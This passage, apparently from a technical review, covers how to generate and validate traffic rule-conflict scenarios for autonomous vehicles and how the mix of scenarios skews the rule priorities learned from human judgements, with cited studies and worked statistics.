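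A high score doesn't necessarily mean good driving. Cornelisse points out that collisions and leaving the road make up half of the score. She took recorded trajectories, deleted every collision and off-road event, and got a score of 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model that imitates recordings collided more often than one that learned mostly by driving against itself, but scored higher (0.755 versus 0.725).

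The weighting is a particular problem for dilemmas. In Cornelisse's test, adding one collision to each of 32 copies of a clean recording cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57. In a forced conflict, some of the ego's trajectories are supposed to end in a collision, so scoring the whole scene would penalise the scenarios a study needs. It makes more sense to score only the other road users, and only until the conflict begins. Even then, the measure ignores the order of events, so a pedestrian who stops at an odd moment could score as well as one who stops at a natural moment.

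Any single measure can also look good for the wrong reason. Lu and colleagues built simulated drivers with adjustable tendencies, such as a preference for low speed. An early version responded to the speed setting six times as strongly as the final one, but only because 76% of its vehicles had stalled. Vehicles in the final version kept 95% of the recorded speed. Checking for stalled vehicles takes little work and would catch the same problem in a set of dilemma scenarios.

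### Learned traffic models as constraints

A model of ordinary traffic can also limit a search. Wu, Wei and colleagues first train a model to generate starting scenes like those in the Waymo recordings. They then retrain only the part that places one extra vehicle, rewarding it for near misses and collisions that are the ego's fault. A penalty grows as the distribution of placements moves away from the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Every vehicle then follows an ordinary driving policy, so none is trying to crash.

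The ego came within three seconds of a collision in 5.64% of these runs, compared with 1.26% of runs that started from recorded scenes. Most realism statistics barely changed, and the exceptions came from a separate setting that made the ego travel more than 25 metres. The distance from recorded traffic rose from 0.18 to 1.18 for starting speeds and from 0.19 to 3.24 for trip lengths.

That shift is less worrying than it looks, because a set of dilemmas has to differ from the recorded traffic. In 20% of the recordings the ego vehicle never moves, and in 30% of the opening frames no other road user is within 10 metres. The important question is whether each scene could plausibly occur, and we can't answer it by comparing averages.

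Researchers can get a similar effect without retraining by generating about eight ordinary scenes and keeping the most critical one. This matched the retrained model on near misses and ego-fault collisions. For dilemmas, they could similarly generate many ordinary scenes and keep those that pass the forced-conflict test.

Templates can use recorded data more directly. *TrafficSignBench* takes its speeds, traffic densities and background-driver settings from nuPlan, a dataset of recorded driving. It picks speeds and densities at a few fixed points in the recorded range, so each group of signs appears with slow and fast starts and in sparse and dense traffic.

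Drawing each value separately can produce an unrealistic combination, even if each value is plausible. Speeds of 54 km/h are common on main roads and parked vans are common on narrow streets, but a van parked on a narrow street where traffic moves at 54 km/h may be rare. Drawing all the values for a scenario from the same recording avoids this problem but gives less control over them.

### What adversarial pressure costs

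Two groups have measured how realism falls as a simulated attacker becomes more aggressive. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (Phoolari, Kara and colleagues, 2026) tested three levels of aggression on 100 scenarios. Nie and colleagues used an adjustable weight to balance aggression against realism. In both studies, a lower score means more realism, but the two scales are not comparable.

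| Test | Aggression | Successful attacks | Unrealism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoolari and colleagues | Low | 18.9% | 0.53 |
| | Medium | 33.6% | 0.58 |
| | High | 47.8% | 0.66 |
| Nie and colleagues, ego replays a recording | None | 16.3% | 0.33 |
| | Half | 50.4% | 0.48 |
| | Full | 76.2% | 1.43 |
| Nie and colleagues, ego reacts | None | 11.2% | 0.33 |
| | Half | 13.7% | 0.50 |
| | Full | 28.4% | 1.47 |

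In the tests by Phoolari and colleagues, the share of attackers that left the road also rose, from 2.8% to 5.8%, and the average impact speed rose from 4.2 to 7.8 m/s. They changed two settings at once, so the results don't show which one caused the increases.

The first half of the increase in aggression in Nie and colleagues' method makes attacks succeed three times as often against an ego that replays a recording, while unrealism rises by less than half. The second half triples unrealism for only 50% more successes. But a replayed ego can't get out of the way, and against an ego that reacts, the first half hardly increases the number of successful attacks.

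A competing method, CAT, succeeded in 94.9% of attacks on the replayed ego vehicle, with an unrealism score of 8.94. It would rank near the top by collisions alone, but few of its scenarios would be realistic enough for a judge to take seriously.

Creating a dilemma takes less pressure than causing a crash, which is the attacker's goal. A dilemma only has to leave the ego vehicle unable to obey every rule, and a badly parked lorry can do that. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) also points out that real road users are not inherently adversarial, so an attacker's trajectory may look unnatural. This is a reason to try ordinary behaviour in an awkward place before using an attacker.

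### Whether the conflict happens in life

*End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) mentions methods that use traffic rules, accident statistics and expert knowledge to build or validate dangerous scenarios. For rule conflicts, researchers could describe each scenario by a few features, such as the type of road, what blocked the view, what the other person did and which rules conflicted. They could then search collision reports and incident records for events with the same features.

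The number of matching reports depends on how detailed the scenario description is. "Pedestrian on a town street" will match thousands of reports, while "pedestrian 12 metres ahead of a car doing 54 km/h" will probably match none, because few reports record the distance. A reasonable compromise is to match the features that create the conflict and ignore the rest.

Collision reports also leave out conflicts that ended without a crash. A swerve like the Waymo car's in Austin may not appear in them, even though it shows which rule took priority. Records of near misses and sudden manoeuvres are a better source, where a company will share them.

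Finding a matching conflict in driving records shows that it can happen, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it can't. Suppose a conflict occurs once in 10 million km of driving and the records cover 5 million km. The chance of finding no example is e^(−0.5), or 61%. In general, if nobody finds an example in N km, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/N per km. For 5 million km, that limit is once in 1.7 million km, or up to 600 cases a year in a fleet that drives a billion km a year.

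Research datasets are far smaller. The Waymo motion data cover a little over 500 hours, according to Phoolari and colleagues. At an average of 30 km/h, that is about 15,000 km, and the expected number of examples of this conflict over that distance is 0.0015. A scenario's absence from that dataset is therefore not a good reason for a designer to discard it.

### Whether judges respond as they would on the road

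Text is the easiest way to present a dilemma, but *Goodness behind a wheel* notes that it leaves out cues people use in real situations and that small changes in wording can alter the answers. Virtual reality supplies more of the cues. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles appeared ahead, and the driver had to choose which to hit. The obstacles were drawn at random from objects, animals and humans. A model that gave each obstacle a single value described the choices well. Severe time pressure made the choices less consistent.

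Unlike that experiment, the two studies in *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) compared virtual reality with text.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 85 | 93 |
| Everyone saw | Text and rendered scenes | Text and rendered scenes, slow and fast |
| Separate groups | Headset or desktop screen | None, all used a headset |
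| Time to decide | About 4 seconds with a headset, unlimited on a desktop | About 4 seconds, or 1.2 to 1.6 seconds |

In both studies, people saved children in about 90% of cases and elderly people in about 10%, with only small differences between conditions. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that the presentation method doesn't strongly influence the decisions.

That conclusion is safer for the order of preferences than for their strength. In the second study, being elderly lowered a potential victim's value by 6.9 on a log-odds scale, where each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Moving from text to rendered scenes raised an elderly victim's value by 4.6 (95% interval 3.0 to 6.3). Elderly people would still rank below younger adults after the full shift, but weights fitted to the two formats would differ a lot. In the first study, the same shift was 1.8, and the interval included zero.

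The first study also found a preference for doing nothing, worth 1.4 on the same scale. Someone who was otherwise indifferent would stay in their lane about 80% of the time. In a study of rule conflicts, this preference would look like a high priority for the lane rule. Designers can check for it by starting some scenarios with the car already moving across the line, so that obeying the lane rule requires action. The second study's estimate was only 0.6 and inconclusive, so the preference may be weak.

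Other dilemmas show a much larger gap between what people say and what they do in a simulator. *Virtual Morality* used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man off a bridge stops a runaway train and saves five others. Of the people who read about it, 10% called the push acceptable and 10% said they would do it. In virtual reality, 63.3% pushed (an odds ratio of about 15.6). *Virtual Morality* suggests that more people pushed in virtual reality because seeing the deaths draws attention to the outcome and away from the act of pushing.

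The gap doesn't appear in every dilemma. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues cite an immersive version of the standard trolley problem in which about 90% of people diverted the trolley, the same share as in the text version. The 2019 paper suggests that traffic dilemmas may be less sensitive to format because they mostly ask people to compare victims, whereas the footbridge dilemma asks them to weigh a moral rule against an outcome.

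Rule conflicts on the road may fall in between. Crossing a solid line to spare a pedestrian also sets a rule against an outcome, although few people object to it as strongly as they do to pushing a man to his death. The small differences in the 2019 studies may therefore not carry over, which researchers can test by showing some of their scenarios in two formats.

Choices in virtual reality aren't a record of real behaviour either, because participants know that nobody will die, and some may push the man out of curiosity. These experiments show that answers can depend on the format, but not which format is closest to what people would do on a real bridge or road.

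### The objection to contrived dilemmas

Critics have long complained that trolley problems are unrealistic. Contrived driving dilemmas may likewise give a misleading picture of ordinary ethics. Most of what makes a driver ethical happens before any dilemma, such as slowing down near parked vans and leaving room for cyclists. A scenario that begins when the pedestrian is already 12 metres ahead leaves out these earlier choices.

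Kasenberg and colleagues reply that such critics often misread the purpose of the trolley problem, which is deliberately contrived to bring out features of human judgement. An experimenter who wants to know how people weigh clearance against staying in lane has to hold everything else constant.

The reply is right when the aim is to rank two rules or estimate the ratio of their weights. The scene can then be as unusual as necessary, as long as the judges understand it and accept its stated facts. But if the aim is to decide how a car should drive in general, the objection is right. In the pedestrian example, the conflict can't occur below about 40 km/h, so a driver who slows to 35 km/h beside the van never faces it. Choices made at 54 km/h don't show whether people would want the car to slow down.

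The objection also applies to training an agent on dilemmas alone. Kasenberg and colleagues give the example of a military drone whose strike would kill a terrorist but also hit four civilians. Software that considers only "fire" and "do nothing" would miss the option of drawing the terrorist away from them. If an agent is trained only on forced conflicts, nothing in its training rewards looking for such an option.

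Even a perfectly realistic study wouldn't settle what a car ought to do. Keeling (2017), in a commentary on *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, objected to programming cars to follow judgements collected in virtual reality. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018), in their *Response*, describe the study as a test of virtual reality as a method for measuring moral behaviour, and as a contribution to the debate. On that narrower reading, the experiment remains valid even if cars shouldn't be programmed to follow its results.

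### Checking the pedestrian scenario

In the program described earlier, a pedestrian hidden behind a van steps out and stands still in front of a car travelling at 15 m/s. This scenario is a good test case because it passes the forced-conflict test in theory.

| Question | What to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the motion possible? | Brakes, steering and lines of sight | Fails as written |
| Do people behave like this? | Walking speeds, stopping and car speeds in recordings | Doubtful in two places |
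| Does it happen? | Collision and near-miss records | Plausible, but the exact timing is impossible to match |
| Would judges respond the same way on the road? | A pilot in two formats | Unknown until someone runs it |

The failure concerns the van, which stands beside the lane. The car is 0.85 metres from the edge of the lane, so a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s is in plain view for at least 0.57 seconds before reaching the car's path. The car covers 8.5 metres in that time, which means a pedestrian who is supposed to appear 12 metres ahead is visible from at least 20.5 metres. The conflict disappears because a car that brakes at once stops in 14.1 metres.

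The designer could let the van stick out into the lane, make the pedestrian run, or give the car a reaction time. Each change shifts the range of distances that forces the conflict, so the designer has to rerun the forced-conflict test.

Some pedestrians freeze in front of a car, but others jump back, which could let the car stay in its lane without hitting anyone. Recordings of people who step into traffic would show how common each reaction is. The car's speed is also questionable, because at 54 km/h it would be breaking a 50 km/h limit before the pedestrian appeared, and judges might blame it for that. The designer should either post a 60 km/h limit or choose a lower speed that still forces the conflict.

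Pedestrians step out from behind parked vehicles, so a search of incident records should find similar events, but it can't confirm the timing. The original conflict band is 3.7 metres deep, and a car at 15 m/s crosses it in about a quarter of a second, which is too short an interval for most witnesses to report.

How quickly the judges should have to respond depends on what the study is for. At 12 metres the car reaches the pedestrian in 0.8 seconds, less than even the fast condition in the 2019 experiments allowed. A driver with so little time would mostly react by reflex. If the aim is to set priorities for a car, which can apply a decision made long in advance, it is better to let the judges watch both trajectories and take their time.

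## How the mix of scenarios changes the priorities learned

A set of scenarios can be lopsided even if every scenario in it is realistic. For example, most of the scenes might take place on fast roads, or most of the pedestrians might step out without looking. The person or program that generated the scenarios sets these proportions. A lopsided mix sometimes only makes the learned priorities less precise, but it can also reverse them.

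### When an odd mix only costs precision

If people apply the same weights everywhere and the fitted model has the right form, the mix of scenarios does little harm. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves this for a broad class of problems in which the situations change between training and use but people's answers to any given situation do not. In these problems, the ordinary fit, which finds the weights that make the collected answers most likely, is already the best fit for the new mix. Adjusting the answers to match the new mix makes the result less precise.

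The mix still affects how precisely researchers can estimate each weight. The error on an estimate shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a rule pair with 25 comparisons has about twice the error of one with 100. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), learning also depends on how clearly people prefer one option and on how well the comparisons connect the options. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) adds that estimates can become unstable when the connections are sparse. For example, if scenarios compare 14 rules only within two separate groups of seven, researchers may learn the order within each group perfectly, but 3,432 combined orders would still be possible.

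All this assumes that researchers select scenarios by features such as road type and speed, not by the answers people give. Dropping the near-unanimous pairs from the dataset of Helou and colleagues as too easy would remove 45% of the data and make people look less decided than they are. Choosing each question by information gain doesn't cause this problem, because the choice depends only on earlier answers.

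### When the mix decides the order

The mix matters much more if priorities vary with context and researchers fit one order to everything. Let rule A be keeping the required distance from pedestrians, and rule B staying in lane. In context X, the pedestrian is on a marked crossing, and 90% of people rank A over B. In context Y, the pedestrian has walked up to the car in the middle of the block, and only 30% do. If s is the share of scenarios in context X, overall support for A over B is

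0.9s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.6s

This equals one half when s is one third. The learned order therefore puts B first if X makes up less than a third of the generated scenarios and A first if it makes up more, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Collecting more answers makes the order of priorities look more certain but doesn't remove the effect of the scenario mix. When X makes up 20% of the scenarios, support for A is 42%. A sample of 100 independent answers would still show a majority for A about 4% of the time, but a sample of 1,000 almost never would.

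No mix of scenarios makes a single order right in both contexts. If X accounts for 60% of real conflicts, putting A first in both contexts agrees with 66% of people's judgements, while putting A first in X and B first in Y agrees with 82%.

Political scientists have documented a version of this problem in conjoint analysis, where respondents choose between two profiles with randomly drawn attributes. This is much like choosing between two trajectories that break different rules. The estimated effect of each attribute is an average over the values of the other attributes, so it depends on how often those values appear. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, by de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, addresses this problem and reports that 88% of the conjoint articles it reviewed from 2014 to 2018 gave every value of an attribute the same probability.

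They reanalysed a 2019 experiment by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 respondents each judged ten pairs of imaginary politicians described by 13 attributes. The experiment chose each attribute's value with equal probability, so two-thirds of the Republican profiles were neutral on abortion or pro-choice. Only three of the 296 real Republican legislators they checked held either position. The table gives the effect of being female on a candidate's chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

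| Mix of profiles | Candidates for Congress | Candidates for president |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | −0.09 | −2.42 |
| Like real Republican legislators | −1.98 | Similar |
| Like real Democratic legislators | +5.69 | Similar |

For Congress, the original result was near zero even though Republican women had a disadvantage and Democratic women had a larger advantage. The presidential estimates hardly moved, although the mix changed just as much. A different mix changes the estimates only when the attributes interact, and the effect of gender in the presidential case depended little on the other attributes.

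Adjusting for one obvious feature may not be enough. For Democratic candidates for Congress, the party label explained less than a fifth of the gap between the two estimates, and the rest came from many small differences. A driving study that corrected only for road type could likewise leave most of the skew in place. This evidence is weaker because De la Cuesta and colleagues used a model fitted to the original answers to simulate answers to the realistic profiles, so no respondents saw the new mix.

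### Two models that preferred hitting a pedestrian

In one pair of trajectories from Helou and colleagues, the ego vehicle hits another vehicle in the first and a pedestrian in the second. Of 34 annotators, 29 judged hitting the vehicle more reasonable. Logistic regression and the random forest both predicted that hitting the pedestrian was more reasonable.

Rarity is one possible explanation. Most violations in the dataset concern clearance from vehicles or staying in lane, and collisions are much less common. The logistic regression also penalizes large weights to limit overfitting. A rule that decides few pairs has little data to offset this penalty, so its weight may come out too small. Helou and colleagues mention giving collision pairs extra weight in training, though they note that about 14% of pairs, or roughly 235, already contain a collision. That figure covers every kind of collision,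 so the number of pairs that set a pedestrian against a vehicle could be far smaller.

Even with plenty of data, the form of the model could produce the same mistake. The collision scores rise with severity. If a light knock to a pedestrian scores 1 and a hard crash into a car scores 8, a linear model that weights pedestrian collisions three times as heavily gives the knock a total of 3 and the crash 8, so it ranks the knock as less bad. The annotators may have been unwilling to make that trade at any speed.

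Adding up weighted scores can't fully explain the error, because the random forest doesn't do that and made the same error. Both models use the differences between two trajectories' scores as inputs. The overlap between pedestrian collisions and pedestrian clearance may have contributed, as may wrong labels, since the videos didn't always show whether a collision had happened.

A follow-up could test whether the error comes from the rarity of collision pairs or from the model's linear form. Researchers could add 50 scenes that set a pedestrian collision against a vehicle collision, vary both impact speeds and refit the models. The error should disappear if rarity caused it. If the linear form did, logistic regression should still fail where the pedestrian's impact is light and the vehicle's is hard. Counting each existing collision pair five times would take less work, but these pairs would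 then make up 45% of the total weight, and the models could fit everyday rules less well.

The experts' rulebook ranked this pair correctly because it puts avoiding collisions with pedestrians at the top, regardless of the data. This is a good reason to fix the few priorities that almost everyone accepts and learn only the rest.

### How each generator skews the mix

Whoever writes the templates sets the mix of scenarios, often without thinking of it as a choice. Exactly half of the everyday scenarios that Chang and colleagues selected include a pedestrian, and their selection method represents unusual combinations of manoeuvres as heavily as common ones. This suits a search for failures, but for learning a single priority order it has the same drawback as the equal probabilities in conjoint studies.

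The forced-conflict test changes the mix again. In the earlier pedestrian example, the band of distances that forces a conflict is 0.7 metres wide at 12 m/s, 3.7 metres at 15 m/s and 11.1 metres at 20 m/s. If a template uses the three speeds equally often and draws distances evenly from one wide range, 72% of the conflicts that pass the test will be at 20 m/s and 4% at 12 m/s. The same physics applies on real roads, but pedestrians probably step out more often on slow streets, so the template would overrepresent high-speed conflicts.

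Falsification skews the mix towards scenes that the tested system handles badly. Suppose contexts X and Y are equally common among the samples, and the system fails in 10% of the X scenes and 40% of the Y scenes. If the search keeps only the failures, X makes up 20% of the resulting set. If the failure rates were reversed, X would make up 80%. Two teams could then ask the same people about the same two rules and publish opposite priority orders, only because they had tested different systems.

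Language models tend to produce familiar stories. A model asked for a pedestrian conflict may repeatedly describe a child chasing a ball, and people might accept a swerve for a child more readily than for an adult who ignored a red light. The mix of scenarios could therefore change the priorities learned from people's judgments. It has no such effect on a benchmark like *DriveCombo*, where a fixed order of priority determines the answers.

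Nobody appears to have measured how much falsification or language models skew a set of rule conflicts, so the shares below are invented. The last two columns follow from those shares.

| Generator | Share of X | Support for A over B | Learned order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates, with equal numbers for each context | 50% | 60% | A first |
| Falsification of a system that fails mostly in Y | 20% | 42% | B first |
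| Falsification of a system that fails mostly in X | 80% | 78% | A first |
| A language model that usually writes about Y | 10% | 36% | B first |

### Reweighting the answers

Importance weighting weights each answer by its context's share of real conflicts divided by that context's share of the set. If X makes up half of real conflicts but 20% of the set, each answer from X counts 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 times and each answer from Y counts 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 times. Support for A over B then rises from 42% to 60%, the same as a set with equal shares would have given.

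Uneven weights make the data less precise. De la Cuesta and colleagues use a standard formula for the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In this example, 1,000 weighted answers give as much information as 640 equally weighted ones. If X scenes made up only 2% of the set, the 1,000 answers would give as much information as 78. If the set had no X scenes, weighting could not make up for their absence.

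It is therefore better to set the mix of scenarios before collecting answers than to adjust the answers afterwards. In the reanalysis of the political experiment, with both offices combined, designing the profiles to match real Democrats gave a range of 1.5 to 3.7 points for the effect of being female. Adjusting the original answers gave a range of −0.2 to 5.9 points, almost three times as wide.

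One design from de la Cuesta and colleagues would suit rule conflicts well. It gives each value of the attribute under study the same probability and draws the other attributes in realistic proportions. A driving study could give each rule pair the same number of scenarios, then draw the road type, weather and behaviour of other road users as they occur in real conflicts between those two rules. This requires data on how often each combination of those features occurs. Researchers who know only how common each feature is can draw them independently, but they then have to assume that no three features interact. De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest a statistical test of that assumption.

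The real proportions are the hardest to find because records of rare conflicts are sparse. Researchers can still work out how wrong their estimate would have to be to change the result. Here they need to know only whether X accounts for more than a third of real conflicts. A plausible range of 45% to 70% would settle the order, but if the range is 20% to 50%, they should report that the order is unsettled.

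### Correcting for selection by outcome

When researchers select scenarios by what the driver did, they need a different correction, which statisticians developed for choice-based sampling. Suppose a team keeps every recorded near miss in which the driver swerved but only one in ten in which the driver braked. If 20% of drivers swerve, the true odds are 1 to 4, but the odds in the team's set are 10 to 4, so 71% of drivers seem to swerve. Dividing those odds by ten, the ratio of the two sampling rates, gives the true odds of 1 to 4.

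In a logistic regression, the same correction subtracts the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, from the constant term for swerving and does not change the rule weights. This works only if the team knows both sampling rates and the model has a constant term. A model with only rule weights will probably account for the 2.3 by lowering the weight of the lane rule, so drivers will seem to care less about staying in their lane than they do.

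A log that contains only violations cannot be corrected this way. Drives that broke no rule are never sampled, so nobody can calculate from the log how often drivers in the same situation found a way to comply.

### Fitting a separate order for each context

Importance weights still lead to a single order, which will be wrong in some contexts, so the alternative is to let the order depend on the context. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) tests a similar idea on simulated contests, with home advantage in sport as a motivating example. A model that included both relevant features of the contests produced better rankings than models that left out one or both.

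In the example with rules A and B, separate estimates for each context would give 90% support in X and 30% in Y, whatever the mix of scenarios. With 100 independent answers per context, the gap of 60 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the difference would be clear. The answers should come from many scenes, though, because people who judge only one crossing scene and one mid-block scene could be reacting to something else that differs between the two videos.

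The researchers also have to know which features define a context. If they split the data by weather when people care about who caused the conflict, each half will still contain a mixture of X and Y, so the original problem remains. Splitting too finely creates another problem, because an order fitted to a single scenario, like those of Chang and colleagues, can easily fit noise.

### Training mainly on dilemmas

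An agent trained only on forced conflicts might also learn to break rules that it could have kept.

The danger for an agent that plans with learned weights is a weight with the wrong sign. Suppose every comparison sets one violation of A against one violation of B, with equal scores. In the usual formula for modeling people who make mistakes, the answers depend only on the difference between the two weights. Weights of 5 and 2 therefore predict the same answers as 3 and 0, or 1 and −2. With the first pair, the agent keeps both rules whenever it can. With the second, it has no reason to avoid breaking B, and with the third, it would break B needlessly, even on an empty road.

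Requiring every weight to be positive prevents this. Researchers can also add control scenarios, in which one trajectory breaks B and the other breaks nothing. If people reliably prefer the second trajectory, B's weight must be above zero. A few such comparisons per rule would determine the sign of each weight. The dataset from Helou and colleagues has only about 23 trajectories that could serve as the one that breaks nothing.

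An agent that learns its behaviour directly instead of planning from explicit weights is harder to protect. Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) report the closest experiment in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*. They built 1,000 scenarios in the CARLA simulator in which an object blocks the ego's lane and the ego must cross a line to pass. The agent learned from rewards and from penalties for collisions, leaving the lane and leaving the road. Near the obstacle, the program cut the lane and road penalties to a tenth of their usual size.

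Ordinary driving made up only the first 3,000 of 40,000 training steps. In the master's thesis behind the paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Qin (2023) reports that the best agent completed more than 70% of its test drives by the end of training. It learned faster and did better with the reduced penalties. When it failed, it had usually returned to its lane too early and hit the obstacle.

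These scenarios would not pass the forced-conflict test on an ordinary car, which could satisfy all three rules by stopping behind the obstacle. The best agent faced a conflict because it couldn't stop. It chose only its sideways position, while its target speed stayed constant.

The results give some evidence that the agent avoids needless violations. The full lane penalty still applied away from the obstacle, and the agent usually returned to its lane after passing. In one drive, with the obstacle near the roadside, the agent got past without breaking any rule. But the reported scores come only from roads with an obstacle, so they don't show whether the agent still drives properly on an empty street.

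A queue at a red light would be a harder test. From above, the last car in the queue looks much like a broken-down car blocking the lane, and an agent trained mostly on blocked lanes might pull out to overtake it. Bogdoll and colleagues also use the simulator's data to decide when the exception applies. A car on the road would have to determine this itself, and a mistake would relax the lane rule where it should still apply.

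In *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*, Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020) trained simulated drivers with and without penalties for breaking traffic rules. The drivers with penalties learned to comply even though this made them less efficient, and overall safety improved. The study did not test dilemma-heavy training, because the drivers could break the rules but were not forced to.

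Researchers could test the effect of the mix directly by training copies of one agent for the same number of steps, with dilemmas making up none, half or nearly all of the scenarios, and counting each copy's avoidable violations on ordinary roads. If the count rose with the share of dilemmas, they would know how much ordinary driving to mix back in.

### Testing on a second generator

Testing a learned order on held-out scenarios from the same generator can't detect a skewed mix, because those scenarios have the same skew. For example, X makes up 20% of the scenes in the falsification set. The order learned from that set puts B first and agrees with 58% of judgements, both on the training scenes and on new scenes from the same search. On the set with 80% X, it agrees with only 22%.

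Researchers should therefore test a learned priority order on scenarios from a different kind of source. For example, they could test an order learned from falsification on scenarios built from templates, and one learned from a language model's stories on recorded near misses. Agreement between similar sources is weaker evidence, because two language models may tend to produce the same stories, and two searches against the same driving system will tend to find the same weaknesses.

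A large drop in agreement doesn't show which set has the better mix, but researchers can find its likely cause by comparing the two sets one rule pair at a time. If people's answers about a pair differ between the sets even when the violations are the same size, some feature of the scenes is changing the priority, and the next round of scenarios should vary that feature on purpose.
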